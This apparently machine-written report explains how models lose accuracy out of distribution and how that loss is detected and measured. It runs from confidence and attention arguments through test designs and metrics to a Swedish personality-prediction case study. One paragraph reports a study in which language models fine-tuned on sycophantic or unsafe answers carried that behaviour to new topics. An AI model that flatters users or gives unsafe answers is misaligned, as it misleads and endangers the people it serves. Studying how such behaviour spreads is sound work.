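Kang and colleagues checked this account in a small digit classifier and a deeper photograph classifier. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank. In separate tests, they calculated what networks would output if a late representation were zero, and the result closely matched the best constant. Networks trained to output both an estimate and its variance gave larger variances as the inputs became stranger, as the best constant requires, so the effect is not simply that all outputs shrink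 on unfamiliar inputs. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead the model.

### Larger inputs and stranger inputs

The two findings concern different kinds of distance. Hein and colleagues increased an input's size without changing its direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern, and their theory limits the size of the inputs.

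A ReLU network without biases can have low confidence on an unfamiliar input and be almost certain when the same input is scaled up. Its output for an input of size r and direction u is r·f(u), where f(u) is its output for an input of size 1 in that direction. Suppose a binary classifier's logit at size 1 is 2 in a familiar direction and 0.2 in an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar input gets a confidence of only 0.55 at size 1, but at size 100 its logit is 20 and its confidence is almost 1.

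Pixel values have a maximum, and there are only finitely many texts of a given length. These limits rule out arbitrarily large inputs, but a model can still be overconfident within them, as the noise experiment showed. Measurements in tables often have no natural limit. For example, entering incomes in cents instead of dollars makes the values a hundred times larger.

On ordinary images, the results of Hein and colleagues partly agree with the drift towards a constant output. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.99 on new digits, 0.82 on letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on smoothed noise. Their object classifier averaged 0.95 on its own test photographs, 0.76 on photographs of other objects, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on noise. It was less confident on all the unfamiliar images than on its test photographs, but of the unfamiliar images, it was most confident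 on the noise, which looks least like a photograph.

### When every distant query gets the same answer

A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a foundation model for tables, trained on millions of artificial datasets. The user supplies labelled rows, called the support set, and new rows, called queries, and the PFN predicts the queries' labels without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) argue in *When to Trust a PFN* that the predictions of two leading PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, should also tend towards a constant because of their attention mechanism.

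Attention represents a query as a weighted average of the support rows, with each weight proportional to e^s, where s is the row's similarity score. If three rows score 5, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, so the representation is close to the most similar row. If no row is especially similar, the scores might be 0.1, 0 and 0, which give weights of about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. As the differences between scores shrink to zero, the weights become equal and the representation becomes the plain average of the support set. Every sufficiently distant query then has the same representation and gets the same class probabilities, so the model's accuracy on these queries is the share that belong to the one class it predicts for them.

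This argument builds on a theorem for a single layer of attention, whereas TabPFN and TabICL have many. It also assumes that the new distribution has almost no overlap with the old one, and that a distant query is about equally similar to every support row. The researchers therefore call the result "the limit point of a trend" rather than a description of any experiment. The equal-similarity assumption is strong. If similarity scores grew in proportion to the size of the query, a very large query's scores would be widely spread, and attention would concentrate on one row. So this argument, too, applies to strange queries rather than merely large ones.

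Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the trend appears in real models, which have many layers. They replaced familiar rows in a test batch with unfamiliar ones and measured how widely the representations spread around their average. On a forest dataset with a severe shift, the spread shrank by a factor of 2.1 in TabPFN and 1.5 in TabICL. On bird photographs with a milder shift, TabPFN's spread fell only from 8.9 to 7.2. The representations moved closer together, as expected from the argument, but were still far from identical.

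The same paper introduces a detector, CALD, that checks whole batches of unlabelled rows. CALD briefly fine-tunes the PFN's final layers to stay correct on a small labelled set of familiar examples while contradicting the model's original answers on the new batch. These two goals conflict more when the new batch is familiar, so the loss on the labelled examples usually ends higher than it does with an unfamiliar batch. CALD raises an alarm if this loss falls within the lowest 5% of losses for familiar batches.

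CALD was tested with both PFNs on seven datasets where the shift clearly reduced accuracy. With the better PFN for each dataset, it detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of them and 71% on the seventh. It also gave many false alarms on shifts that did little harm, including on nearly every batch of a bank-marketing dataset. It mostly missed concept shift. Changing the correct labels but not the inputs lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of ten datasets CALD's results were about the same as with no shift.

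### Distance and error on tissue images

Philosophers of science say that a theory predicts evidence only if nobody built it to fit that evidence. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that most successful outputs of machine-learning models are not predictions in this sense, because they rely on patterns from the training data. To measure how far an output is from those data, they use the model's internal representations, scaled to length 1:

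S = (average distance to the k nearest training inputs) / √2

The features in their image classifier are never negative, so two representations can be at most √2 apart and S lies between 0 and 1. With k = 1, a score of 0 means the input has the same scaled representation as a training example, and a score of 1 means its representation is at right angles to those of all the training examples.

The researchers trained the classifier to recognise breast cancer in lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on 34,904 image patches from another, which prepared and stained its slides differently. The classifier ranked a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one 98% of the time at the first hospital and 94% of the time at the second. With k = 10, the median S at the second hospital was 0.11 for correctly classified patches and 0.19 for misclassified ones.

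Errors were therefore more common far from the training data, but the scores for correct and wrong answers overlapped. Nine in ten correct answers had an S below 0.21, so a system that rejected everything above 0.19 would reject only half the errors, along with at least a tenth of the correct answers. The score didn't clearly separate the hospitals either. Depending on k, the median for correct answers was between 0.10 and 0.18 at the first hospital and between 0.10 and 0.19 at the second. Although the second hospital was a new domain, most of the patches the model classified correctly there were about as close to the training data as new patches from the first.

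Among correct answers, confidence was also close to 1 up to an S of about 0.15, then fell roughly in a straight line. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a higher S always went with lower confidence. Because this result covers only correct answers, it doesn't show how often the model was confidently wrong. S also ignores the size of a representation. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all of a training image's pixel values by ten would leave its S at 0 with k = 1 but raise the model's confidence in its answer.

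Pizzochero and Ratti also tested ESM-2, a much larger model that fills in missing parts of proteins, on 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, years after its training data were collected. For its correct answers, the median S was 0.17 with k = 10. They conclude that most new proteins are close to what the model trained on. But the median rose only from 0.16 for the single nearest protein in their sample of the training data to 0.22 for the nearest tenth of the sample. The scores may be low partly because ESM-2 represents most proteins similarly.

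### When confidence can warn of an unfamiliar input

Low confidence is most likely to reveal an unfamiliar input if the input contains little that the model associates with any class, is not unusually large, and leads the model back to a default answer that is itself uncertain. A classifier with ten equally common classes has such a default, since each class gets a probability of 0.1. If 95% of the training examples belong to one class, the default has a confidence of 0.95, so an output close to it gives little warning that the input is unfamiliar.

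Confidence is less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs that share features with a known class. Letters share features with digits, so the digit classifier was more confident about letters than about clothing. Confidence fails completely as a signal if someone searches for misleading inputs. When Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images to raise a classifier's confidence, average confidence reached 1.00 for all four of their ordinarily trained classifiers, although the adjusted images still looked nothing like the training images.

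The same level of confidence can also mean different things in different models. The object classifier averaged 0.76 on unfamiliar objects, well below its usual 0.95, but a classifier trained to distinguish a hundred kinds of object averaged 0.75 on its own test images. A drop from a model's usual confidence is therefore more informative than a fixed threshold, and detecting one requires a record of the model's confidence on familiar inputs.

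Nguyen and colleagues also required such a fall in confidence before CALD raises an alarm. In a test with TabPFN, this increased the share of harmless shifts that correctly triggered no alarm from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. CALD could still miss a harmful shift if the model is overconfident, because the model's confidence might not fall when its accuracy does.

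## How is the loss of accuracy measured?

Developers usually measure the loss by testing a model twice, once on held-out examples from its training domain and once on labelled examples from a different domain. The result depends on the second domain and the metric they choose. Without labels from the new domain, they can only estimate the loss, and the estimates are often wrong when the model relies on a shortcut.

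### Five test designs

| Design | Example for a personality model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Train on a random 90% of one forum's posts and test on the rest | Accuracy on more posts from that forum |
| Held-out domain | Train on three forums and test on a fourth | The loss on one new source |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Train four times, each time testing on a different one of the four forums | How the loss varies between sources |
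| Later time period | Train on posts up to 2023 and test on posts from 2025 | The loss as topics and language change |
| External dataset | Test on texts that another team collected and scored | The loss when the methods of collection and scoring may differ too |

Miller, Taori and colleagues used several of these designs in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained classifiers on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. They tested wildlife classifiers on photographs from cameras in new places. They also took classifiers trained on one collection of small photographs and tested them on another with the same ten classes.

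An external dataset often differs from the training data in several ways, which makes a loss of accuracy hard to explain. The Swedish cover letters differed from the training texts both in genre and in how the researchers obtained the scores, and the test result alone can't show which difference mattered more.

A single held-out domain may be unusually easy or hard, so researchers leave out each domain in turn. With PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this means training four times. The average can still hide a failure on one domain, since accuracies of 85%, 85%, 85% and 45% average 75%. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that tests on new domains mostly focus on average accuracy, while tests on under-represented subgroups focus on the worst group, though it is easy to report both.

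A held-out domain stops being unseen if developers use its scores to choose between versions of a model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore treats a training method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing the final model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the usual protocol for not restricting which pretrained models researchers may start from, since a pretrained model may already have learned from the test domain.

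### Leakage in a random split

A random split between training and test data can overstate accuracy even within the training domain. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) trained a network to replace one slow step in the simulation of a collapsing star. The step calculates how neutrinos and matter affect each other in every cell at every moment. They took 2.7 million records from one simulated collapse and held out a random tenth for testing.

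The network's R² on the held-out tenth of the data was 0.98 for the electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron) and 0.87–0.94 for the other outputs. On a new run of the simulation at a finer resolution, R² was still 0.90–0.98 for the electron fraction, but it fell to 0.29–0.45 for the change in momentum and 0.06–0.32 for the change in energy.

Successive states of a simulation are nearly identical, so most of the held-out states had near-duplicates in the training set. The researchers had tried to prevent this by assigning whole stretches of consecutive records to one set or the other, but that wasn't enough because all the stretches came from the same collapse. Part of the drop may also be a real effect of the change in resolution, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of the near-duplicates. A personality dataset has a similar problem if one writer's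 posts appear in both the training and test sets, because the model can learn to recognise the writer. Keeping all of each writer's posts in the same set avoids this.

Even the new run was an easier test than actual use. When the network replaces the original step in a live simulation, its outputs affect its next inputs, so small errors can lead it to states that no real collapse would reach. One network with an R² of 0.98 crashed the simulation within two steps. Thümmler and Kuroda compared fourteen networks and found that their errors on a common test set did not predict how long the simulation would last. The rank correlation was −0.04 after allowing for whether a network had trained on a narrow or a broad range of conditions. Two versions of the same network had errors within 3% of each other, but the simulation lasted 56 steps with one and 397 with the other.

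### Mean absolute error, R² and correlation

Three metrics are common for models that predict a score. In their formulas, y is the correct score, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average correct score in the test set.

- Mean absolute error is the average of |y − ŷ|, in the same units as the scores.
- R² is 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)². Always guessing ȳ gives 0.
- Correlation is the covariance of y and ŷ divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 whenever the predictions rise in a straight line with the correct scores, however far away from them they are.

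Suppose the correct scores have a variance of 0.26 and a model's predictions are always 1 point too high. The correlation is 1, because the predictions rise and fall exactly with the scores. But every squared error is 1, so R² is 1 − 1/0.26, or about −2.8. The mean absolute error is 1, whereas always guessing the average would give at most 0.51, the standard deviation of the scores.

This model ranks people perfectly, but its scores are badly wrong. Someone who saw only the correlation would trust the scores too much, while R² alone might lead them to discard a model that would be perfect with 1 subtracted from every prediction. A few labelled examples from the new domain would be enough to discover this correction. Real shifts can cause similar errors. In the satellite study, for example, the simplest emulator's methane predictions were consistently too low in later years.

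R² also depends on how much the test scores vary. If the average squared error is 0.13, R² is 0.5 when the variance of the scores is 0.26 but 0 when the variance is 0.13. A lower R² in a new domain may therefore mean only that people's scores vary less there, in which case the mean absolute error would stay about the same.

A report should also include the score of a constant guess. R² already compares the model with one, but it uses the test set's average, which a user in a new domain wouldn't know. The best constant available to that user is the training average. If the training average is 0.3 points away from the test average and the variance is again 0.26, guessing it gives an R² of about −0.35. A model with an R² of −0.2 would then be poor, but still better than that guess.

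Comparing a model with a baseline can change how large a loss looks. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested simple models that grade learners' language skills from their writing, using a language model's internal representations. The metric was quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of grades and penalises large disagreements more. The average fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of texts to 0.379 on new ones, a loss of about a third. But the average lead over the baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043, a loss of about 70%.

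### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data, which is useful because labelling a new test set for every model and domain is expensive. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its OOD accuracy. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line.

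The line is clearest on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the value that has that share of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. Suppose a new domain lowers every model's probit value by 0.5. A model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy gets 69.1% in the new domain, and one with 97.7% gets 93.3%. The first model loses 15 percentage points and the second about 4, although both lie on the same line.

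The R² of the fitted line was 0.98 for the satellite images and above 0.99 for several collections of everyday photographs. This R² measures how closely the points follow the line, and it can be 1 even if every model loses a lot of accuracy. Old and new types of model mostly lay on the same line. Changing a model's settings, training length or number of training examples moved the model along the line but rarely off it. Anyone who has tested some models in both domains can therefore predict a new model's OOD accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy, but fitting the line requires labels from the new domain.

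*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found the same relation in newer models. All nine foundation models for tables that it tested lost accuracy under shift, and those that were more accurate in-distribution were generally more accurate out-of-distribution. Models pretrained on real tables did best in the new domains, but their accuracy dropped about as much as that of models pretrained on artificial tables.

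### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had accuracies from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on tissue images from a new hospital. Later work has identified conditions under which models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

One such condition is that models memorise wrong labels. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images where the region was a partial shortcut to the answer. They also corrupted labels at random, with a probability of one half. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and weakly positive when the models didn't fit all the corrupted labels.

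A model can memorise a wrong label only by using image features that are irrelevant to the correct answer. This may do little harm on familiar data, but if a shift changes many of those features together, their small effects can add up to a wrong answer. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. In their simulations, larger datasets with noisy labels raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the models had more wrong labels to memorise.

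A line for a whole test set can also hide the opposite trend in part of it. Suppose a better model raises accuracy on ordinary photographs from 70% to 90% but lowers it on night photographs from 60% to 40%. If a fifth of the photographs were taken at night, overall accuracy still rises from 68% to 80%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built an algorithm to search for such subsets. On wildlife photographs from a new camera, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.89 overall but −0.77 in a subset of up to 1,000 pictures, about 16% of the total. The subset included partly hidden animals and infrared shots. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 in a subset containing 77% of the images.

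Because an algorithm that searches for negative correlations might find them by chance, the researchers used separate sets of models to choose the subsets and to test them. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the images that models most often misclassified showed only weak correlations, so the algorithm wasn't simply selecting the hardest cases. Some datasets had only very small subsets with negative correlations. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and concludes that the line appears because popular test sets lack the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. If so, a good fit on such a test set is weak evidence that a model will perform well when a shortcut stops working.

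In-distribution accuracy may also be a poor guide to how useful a model's representations are for new classes. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) trained image networks on ten classes, then fitted a simple classifier to their frozen internal representations to recognise other classes. Some measures of how the representations are arranged predicted this classifier's accuracy better than the usual in-distribution measures, which predicted it only weakly.

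### A similar line for learned behaviour

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a linear relationship in behaviour instead of accuracy. They fine-tuned five language models on questions about one topic, such as medicine, paired with answers that were either unsafe or sycophantic (too agreeable or flattering). They then measured how often the models gave such answers on that topic and on others, such as home repairs. A steep line is usually bad here, because it means unwanted behaviour spreads easily to other topics.

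For each of 14 pairs of topics, a single line on the probit scale fitted the results of all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. Predicting the results of a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. When unsafe behaviour spread from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The line therefore gives a useful first estimate for a new model, but it is less reliable for unsafe behaviour.

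Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned on the original topic. For unsafe answers, fine-tuning only the last three layers gave a shallower line than fine-tuning only the first three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behaviour was about as common on new topics as on the original one.

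### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Developers often have many unlabelled inputs from a new domain, and they can use a classifier's confidence to estimate its accuracy on them. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20% of held-out forum posts. The developers find the confidence threshold that 20% of those posts fall below, say 0.70. If 35% of the unlabelled cover letters fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate on cover letters is 35%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) follows the same steps, but replaces the classifier's confidence with a score that draws on the predictions of two models.

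A second way uses agreement between models. Two models agree on an input if they give the same answer, so measuring agreement requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies in two domains lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of models lie on a line with the same slope and intercept. Developers can therefore train several models, measure how often pairs of them agree in each domain, fit the line, and use it to convert each model's known accuracy into an estimate for the new domain. For example, if the line lowers every probit value by 0.5, an accuracy of 84% becomes an estimate of 69%. On the two datasets where accuracy didn't follow a line, agreement didn't either, so a poor linear fit between agreement rates is a sign that the estimates may be unreliable.

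In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of this kind on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by their true accuracy, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (perfect). They preferred this to the R² of a fitted line, which was 0.88 in one case where the ranking was almost reversed. The table shows the results for the two methods on some of the datasets.

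| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial noise and blur | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Blond men, where most blond people in training were women | 0.39 | 0.16 |
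| Chest X-rays from an under-represented subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Most of the methods worked on artificial distortions, which earlier studies had used most often, but many failed on natural shifts, and none worked on every dataset. Shortcuts explain some of the worst results. Classifiers that had learned to associate blond hair with women were often confident that blond men weren't blond, so their errors couldn't be detected from their confidence. Agreement has the same weakness, because models that share a shortcut will agree on the same wrong answers. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that the estimated accuracies are right, since every estimate could be 20 points too high.

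None of these methods can fully account for concept shift, because unlabelled inputs can't reveal it. Labelling even a small random sample avoids this problem. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen letters, its accuracy on letters from that source is probably between 71% and 87%, whatever the type of shift.

### Forecasting a loss during training

A loss of accuracy might also be predictable before it happens, without any data from the new domain. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using images with a coloured pixel in the corner that indicated the correct group. The OOD test used the same images without the pixel. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a while before diverging.

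A simple predictor predicted whether a lasting gap of more than 5 percentage points would open within the next 200 training steps. Its inputs were nine measurements from the previous 100 steps, such as the loss, the network's average confidence and the size of its weight changes. On a balanced set of cases it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a predictor based only on how long training had lasted. In runs where no gap appeared, it gave a false warning at about 3% of the moments tested.

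The predictor's accuracy fell to 58% on a different type of network, so the predictor itself generalised poorly out of distribution. A version that used only confidence and entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probabilities, scored 66% on the original type and 65% on the new one. The experiment shows that a warning signal can exist, but only under very favourable conditions. The networks were tiny, the shortcut was perfect, and Monin left out runs in which the gap opened too early. Nobody knows yet whether such a signal would work for large models or less obvious shortcuts.

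### What is new to a model trained on the web?

All these tests depend on knowing which inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Testers often don't know this when the model was trained on much of the public web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale datasets cover so many domains that they may include the one meant for testing.

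CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, did well on sketches, which are out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection made up mostly of photographs. But CLIP was trained on web images, which include many sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared a set of test sketches with LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned web images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was right on 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data, and on up to 69% of those with duplicates.

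To find out how much this overlap mattered, the researchers removed every web image that was more similar to a test image than anything in ImageNet was, then trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's success. The experiment doesn't show how CLIP would do if it were trained without any sketches, because the remaining data could still include sketches that weren't close to the test images.

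Another approach is to invent inputs that the web is unlikely to contain. Blur and noise were once standard OOD tests for image classifiers, but both are common in web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, these images were farther from the web data than the earlier test images were (about 70 against 40). Models also did worse on them, but this is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity, since a distortion can be hard because it destroys information. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people who took the same test, so their robustness isn't limited to distortions that are common on the web.

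For language models, *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends assuming that any openly available test was in the training data. On that assumption, a trustworthy test must be secret or newer than the model. Researchers do not yet have a good way to measure how much contamination affects results. Overlap with the training data is also a matter of degree. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces a contamination score for a dataset, based on how a model responds to extra examples from that dataset. Datasets the model had trained on scored high, and among the others, those most closely related to the training data scored highest.

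A language model can face an unfamiliar task even when the text is familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model may look robust because a test resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goal, the form of the interaction or a hidden assumption changes. A web-trained model has probably processed many cover letters, but few or none paired with their writers' questionnaire scores. A test report for such a model should state separately whether the texts and the correct answers were public before training ended.

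## How well do personality models trained on one kind of text work on another?

Personality models predict traits modestly well on new texts from their training domain, but much worse on other kinds of text, where they often do no better than a constant guess. It is hard to say how much of this drop is due to the change in text, because the best-documented test also changed how personality was measured.

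### From texts to trait scores

To build a text-to-trait model, developers collect texts from many writers, obtain a score for each trait, turn every text into a list of numbers, and fit a function that predicts the scores from those numbers. They usually treat each of the Big Five traits as a separate task.

The list of numbers can be short or very long. The program LIWC calculates the share of a text's words in each of several dozen categories, such as positive emotion or self-reference. Other models count every short sequence of words or characters, which can give tens of thousands of numbers. One of Akrami and colleagues' Swedish models used pairs of words and sequences of four characters, with less weight on sequences that occur in many texts. Their better model was a general Swedish language model, trained on Wikipedia and two of the forums, which they then fine-tuned on the students'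 ratings.

Three English-language datasets recur in this research.

| Dataset | Writers | Texts | Source of the Big Five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Mostly first-year students at two American universities | 2,479 essays, each the result of 20 minutes of writing down whatever came to mind | The student's own questionnaire, usually reduced to "high" or "low" |
| myPersonality | Facebook users who took a personality test in an app | Status updates and other Facebook data | The user's own questionnaire |
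| PANDORA | Reddit users | More than 3 million comments by 1,608 users with Big Five scores | Online test results that users had posted |

All three have weaknesses. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) warns that high-or-low labels may oversimplify the essay writers' traits, since two students just on either side of the dividing line get opposite labels. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, a 2021 review by Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, notes that the two papers usually credited with the essays both mention collecting at least two per student. If the shared file includes more than one essay per student, a random split can put the same student in the training and test sets. Sourati and colleagues describe a version with 2,348 essays, each by a different author, which would avoid this problem.

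The myPersonality project had Big Five scores for more than 100,000 users but stopped sharing its data in 2018. Many studies use a public extract with only 250 users.

Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (*PANDORA Talks*, 2020) built the PANDORA dataset by searching Reddit for comments in which people reported their personality test results. The results came from at least a dozen tests with different scales, so the researchers converted them to percentiles. The average user was at about the 63rd percentile for openness but the 37th for extraversion. A model trained on PANDORA therefore learns from an unusually introverted group.

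Even within one domain, the predictions are only modestly accurate. The best correlations between predicted and reported scores in PANDORA were between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the trait. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues, in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, gave a proper questionnaire to 1,105 Reddit users from fiction-writing communities and reached an average correlation of 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in people's scores. Because this is close to the PANDORA results, the untidy way PANDORA's scores were collected is probably not what limits its models' accuracy.

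### Self-reports and observer ratings

All the scores in the table are self-reports. The alternative is an observer rating, in which someone who doesn't know the writer judges the trait from the text. The two methods can produce quite different scores. A shy person who uses a lot of exclamation marks may strike a stranger as extraverted, and strangers often agree with each other more than with the writer.

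Observer ratings are much easier to predict than self-reports. Novikov and colleagues cite work on 300 users of the photo site Flickr, where models predicted traits from the pictures each person had liked. The predictions correlated at 0.22–0.28 with the users' own questionnaire answers and at 0.54–0.70 with strangers' ratings. A likely reason is that the strangers and the model had the same information. When raters see only a text, their ratings depend on that text and their own habits and mistakes, whereas questionnaire answers also reflect a lifetime of behaviour that the text may not mention.

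So a high score for predicting observer ratings shows that a model can reproduce a stranger's first impression. The Swedish study unintentionally raised the separate question of whether the model can also predict what writers report about themselves.

### The Swedish model at home

Akrami and colleagues downloaded more than 70 million texts from the four websites and had students rate extracts of two to five sentences and at most 160 words. At first, almost every extract got only one rating, from one student for one trait. The resulting 39,370 rated texts were nearly useless for training. The average R² was about zero in cross-validation, where a model trains on four fifths of the data and is tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation.

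The ratings were part of the problem. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the students' ratings scored 0.51 for agreeableness, 0.07 for extraversion and −0.26 for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.

The researchers then made a smaller dataset of 2,774 texts with an average of 4.5 ratings each. They chose them from texts that a student had already rated −3 or 3, reasoning that the writer's personality would be clearer in these. The fine-tuned language model now reached an average R² of 0.49, and 0.75 for agreeableness.

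The improvement is real, because more ratings per text make the labels less noisy, but the choice of texts inflates the 0.49 figure. Picking texts from the two ends of the scale spreads the scores out and removes many of the bland posts that make the task hard. The researchers did not test this model on randomly chosen forum posts, so nobody knows how well it would have done on ordinary writing from the sites that supplied its training data.

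### The Swedish model away from home

The first outside test used the 186 cover letters, which came from a master's thesis project. The second used texts by 68 psychology students who had filled in a personality questionnaire and described themselves in about 450 words, each on a set theme such as politics, food or family. The table gives R² for each trait, and the variance of the correct scores on the web texts and the letters. The variances for the letters are calculated from the published errors.

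| Trait | R², web texts | R², cover letters | R², self-descriptions | Variance, web texts | Variance, cover letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.55 | −0.36 | −2.75 | 3.85 | 0.65 |
| Extraversion | 0.34 | −0.41 | −0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Openness | 0.40 | −0.69 | −1.67 | 2.98 | 0.47 |
| Agreeableness | 0.75 | −4.56 | −5.72 | 2.33 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.39 | −0.70 | −1.16 | 3.08 | 0.52 |
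| Average | 0.49 | −1.34 | −2.44 | 2.61 | 0.50 |

The model failed for every trait on both the letters and the self-descriptions. Agreeableness, the trait it predicted best on the web texts, had the worst R² on both.

Yet its mean absolute error was slightly lower on the letters (0.80 points) than on the web texts (0.84). R² still fell sharply because the letter writers' scores varied far less. For agreeableness, the mean squared error on the letters was 1.44 and R² was −4.56, so the variance must have been about 0.26 (1.44/5.56). Always guessing the letter writers' average would therefore have given a squared error of 0.26, less than a fifth of the model's. On the web texts, where the variance was 2.33, the same squared error of 1.44 would have given an R² of 0.38.

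The same calculation for all five traits shows that the fall in average R² from 0.49 in cross-validation to −1.34 on the letters mostly reflects a narrower range of people and scores, rather than larger errors. If the letter writers' scores had varied as much as the scores of the web texts, the model's actual errors on the letters would have given an average R² of about 0.51. However, small errors are easy to achieve when nearly everyone is close to the average, and the model's average squared error on the letters was still about twice that of guessing the letter writers' average every time.

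A negative R² doesn't show that the model ranked people by agreeableness no better than chance, since its scores may have been too low or too high overall. The paper doesn't report a correlation, which would have helped to settle this. It also doesn't explain how the researchers converted questionnaire answers to the students' scale of −3 to 3, and a mismatch there could have added to the errors.

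The model's predicted ratings could plausibly be off in their overall level, because more than half of the training texts came from the two political news sites, where students tended to give ratings below zero. People probably also rate themselves more kindly in a questionnaire than strangers do after reading their angriest comments.

### Two changes at once

Both outside tests used a different kind of text and also switched the labels from observer ratings to self-reports, and the effects of these two changes can't be separated using the published results.

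Other research suggests that the change of label from observer ratings to self-reports could have lowered R² considerably by itself. An R² of 0.49 requires a correlation of at least 0.7, which is in the range that models achieve for observer ratings. For self-reports, the highest results that Novikov and colleagues considered credible were between 0.42 and 0.48. Even with perfect adjustment of the scale, a correlation of 0.48 gives an R² of only 0.23. So if the forum writers had filled in questionnaires, the Swedish model would probably have lost more than half of its R² even on forum text.

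The label can't be the whole explanation. The letters and the self-descriptions both had self-report labels with an average variance of about 0.50, but the model's average squared error was 0.97 on the letters and 1.59 on the self-descriptions, so the difference must come from the texts or the people. Most of it comes from emotional stability, where the error tripled. Akrami and colleagues note that low stability often shows up in writing as anger or fear. A calm student might also write angrily about politics, which could mislead the model, but with only 68 students this is a guess.

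Two further experiments would separate the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the type of label, and neither requires a new model. Students could rate the cover letters in the same way as the forum posts, so that only the text changes. Forum writers could also fill in the questionnaire, which would change only the label.

### What the wider field has found

Novikov and colleagues collected 218 studies, published from 2017 onwards, that trained models to predict personality from digital records. Only 44 of them, or about 20%, clearly reported using separate data for training the model, choosing between versions of it, and running the final test.

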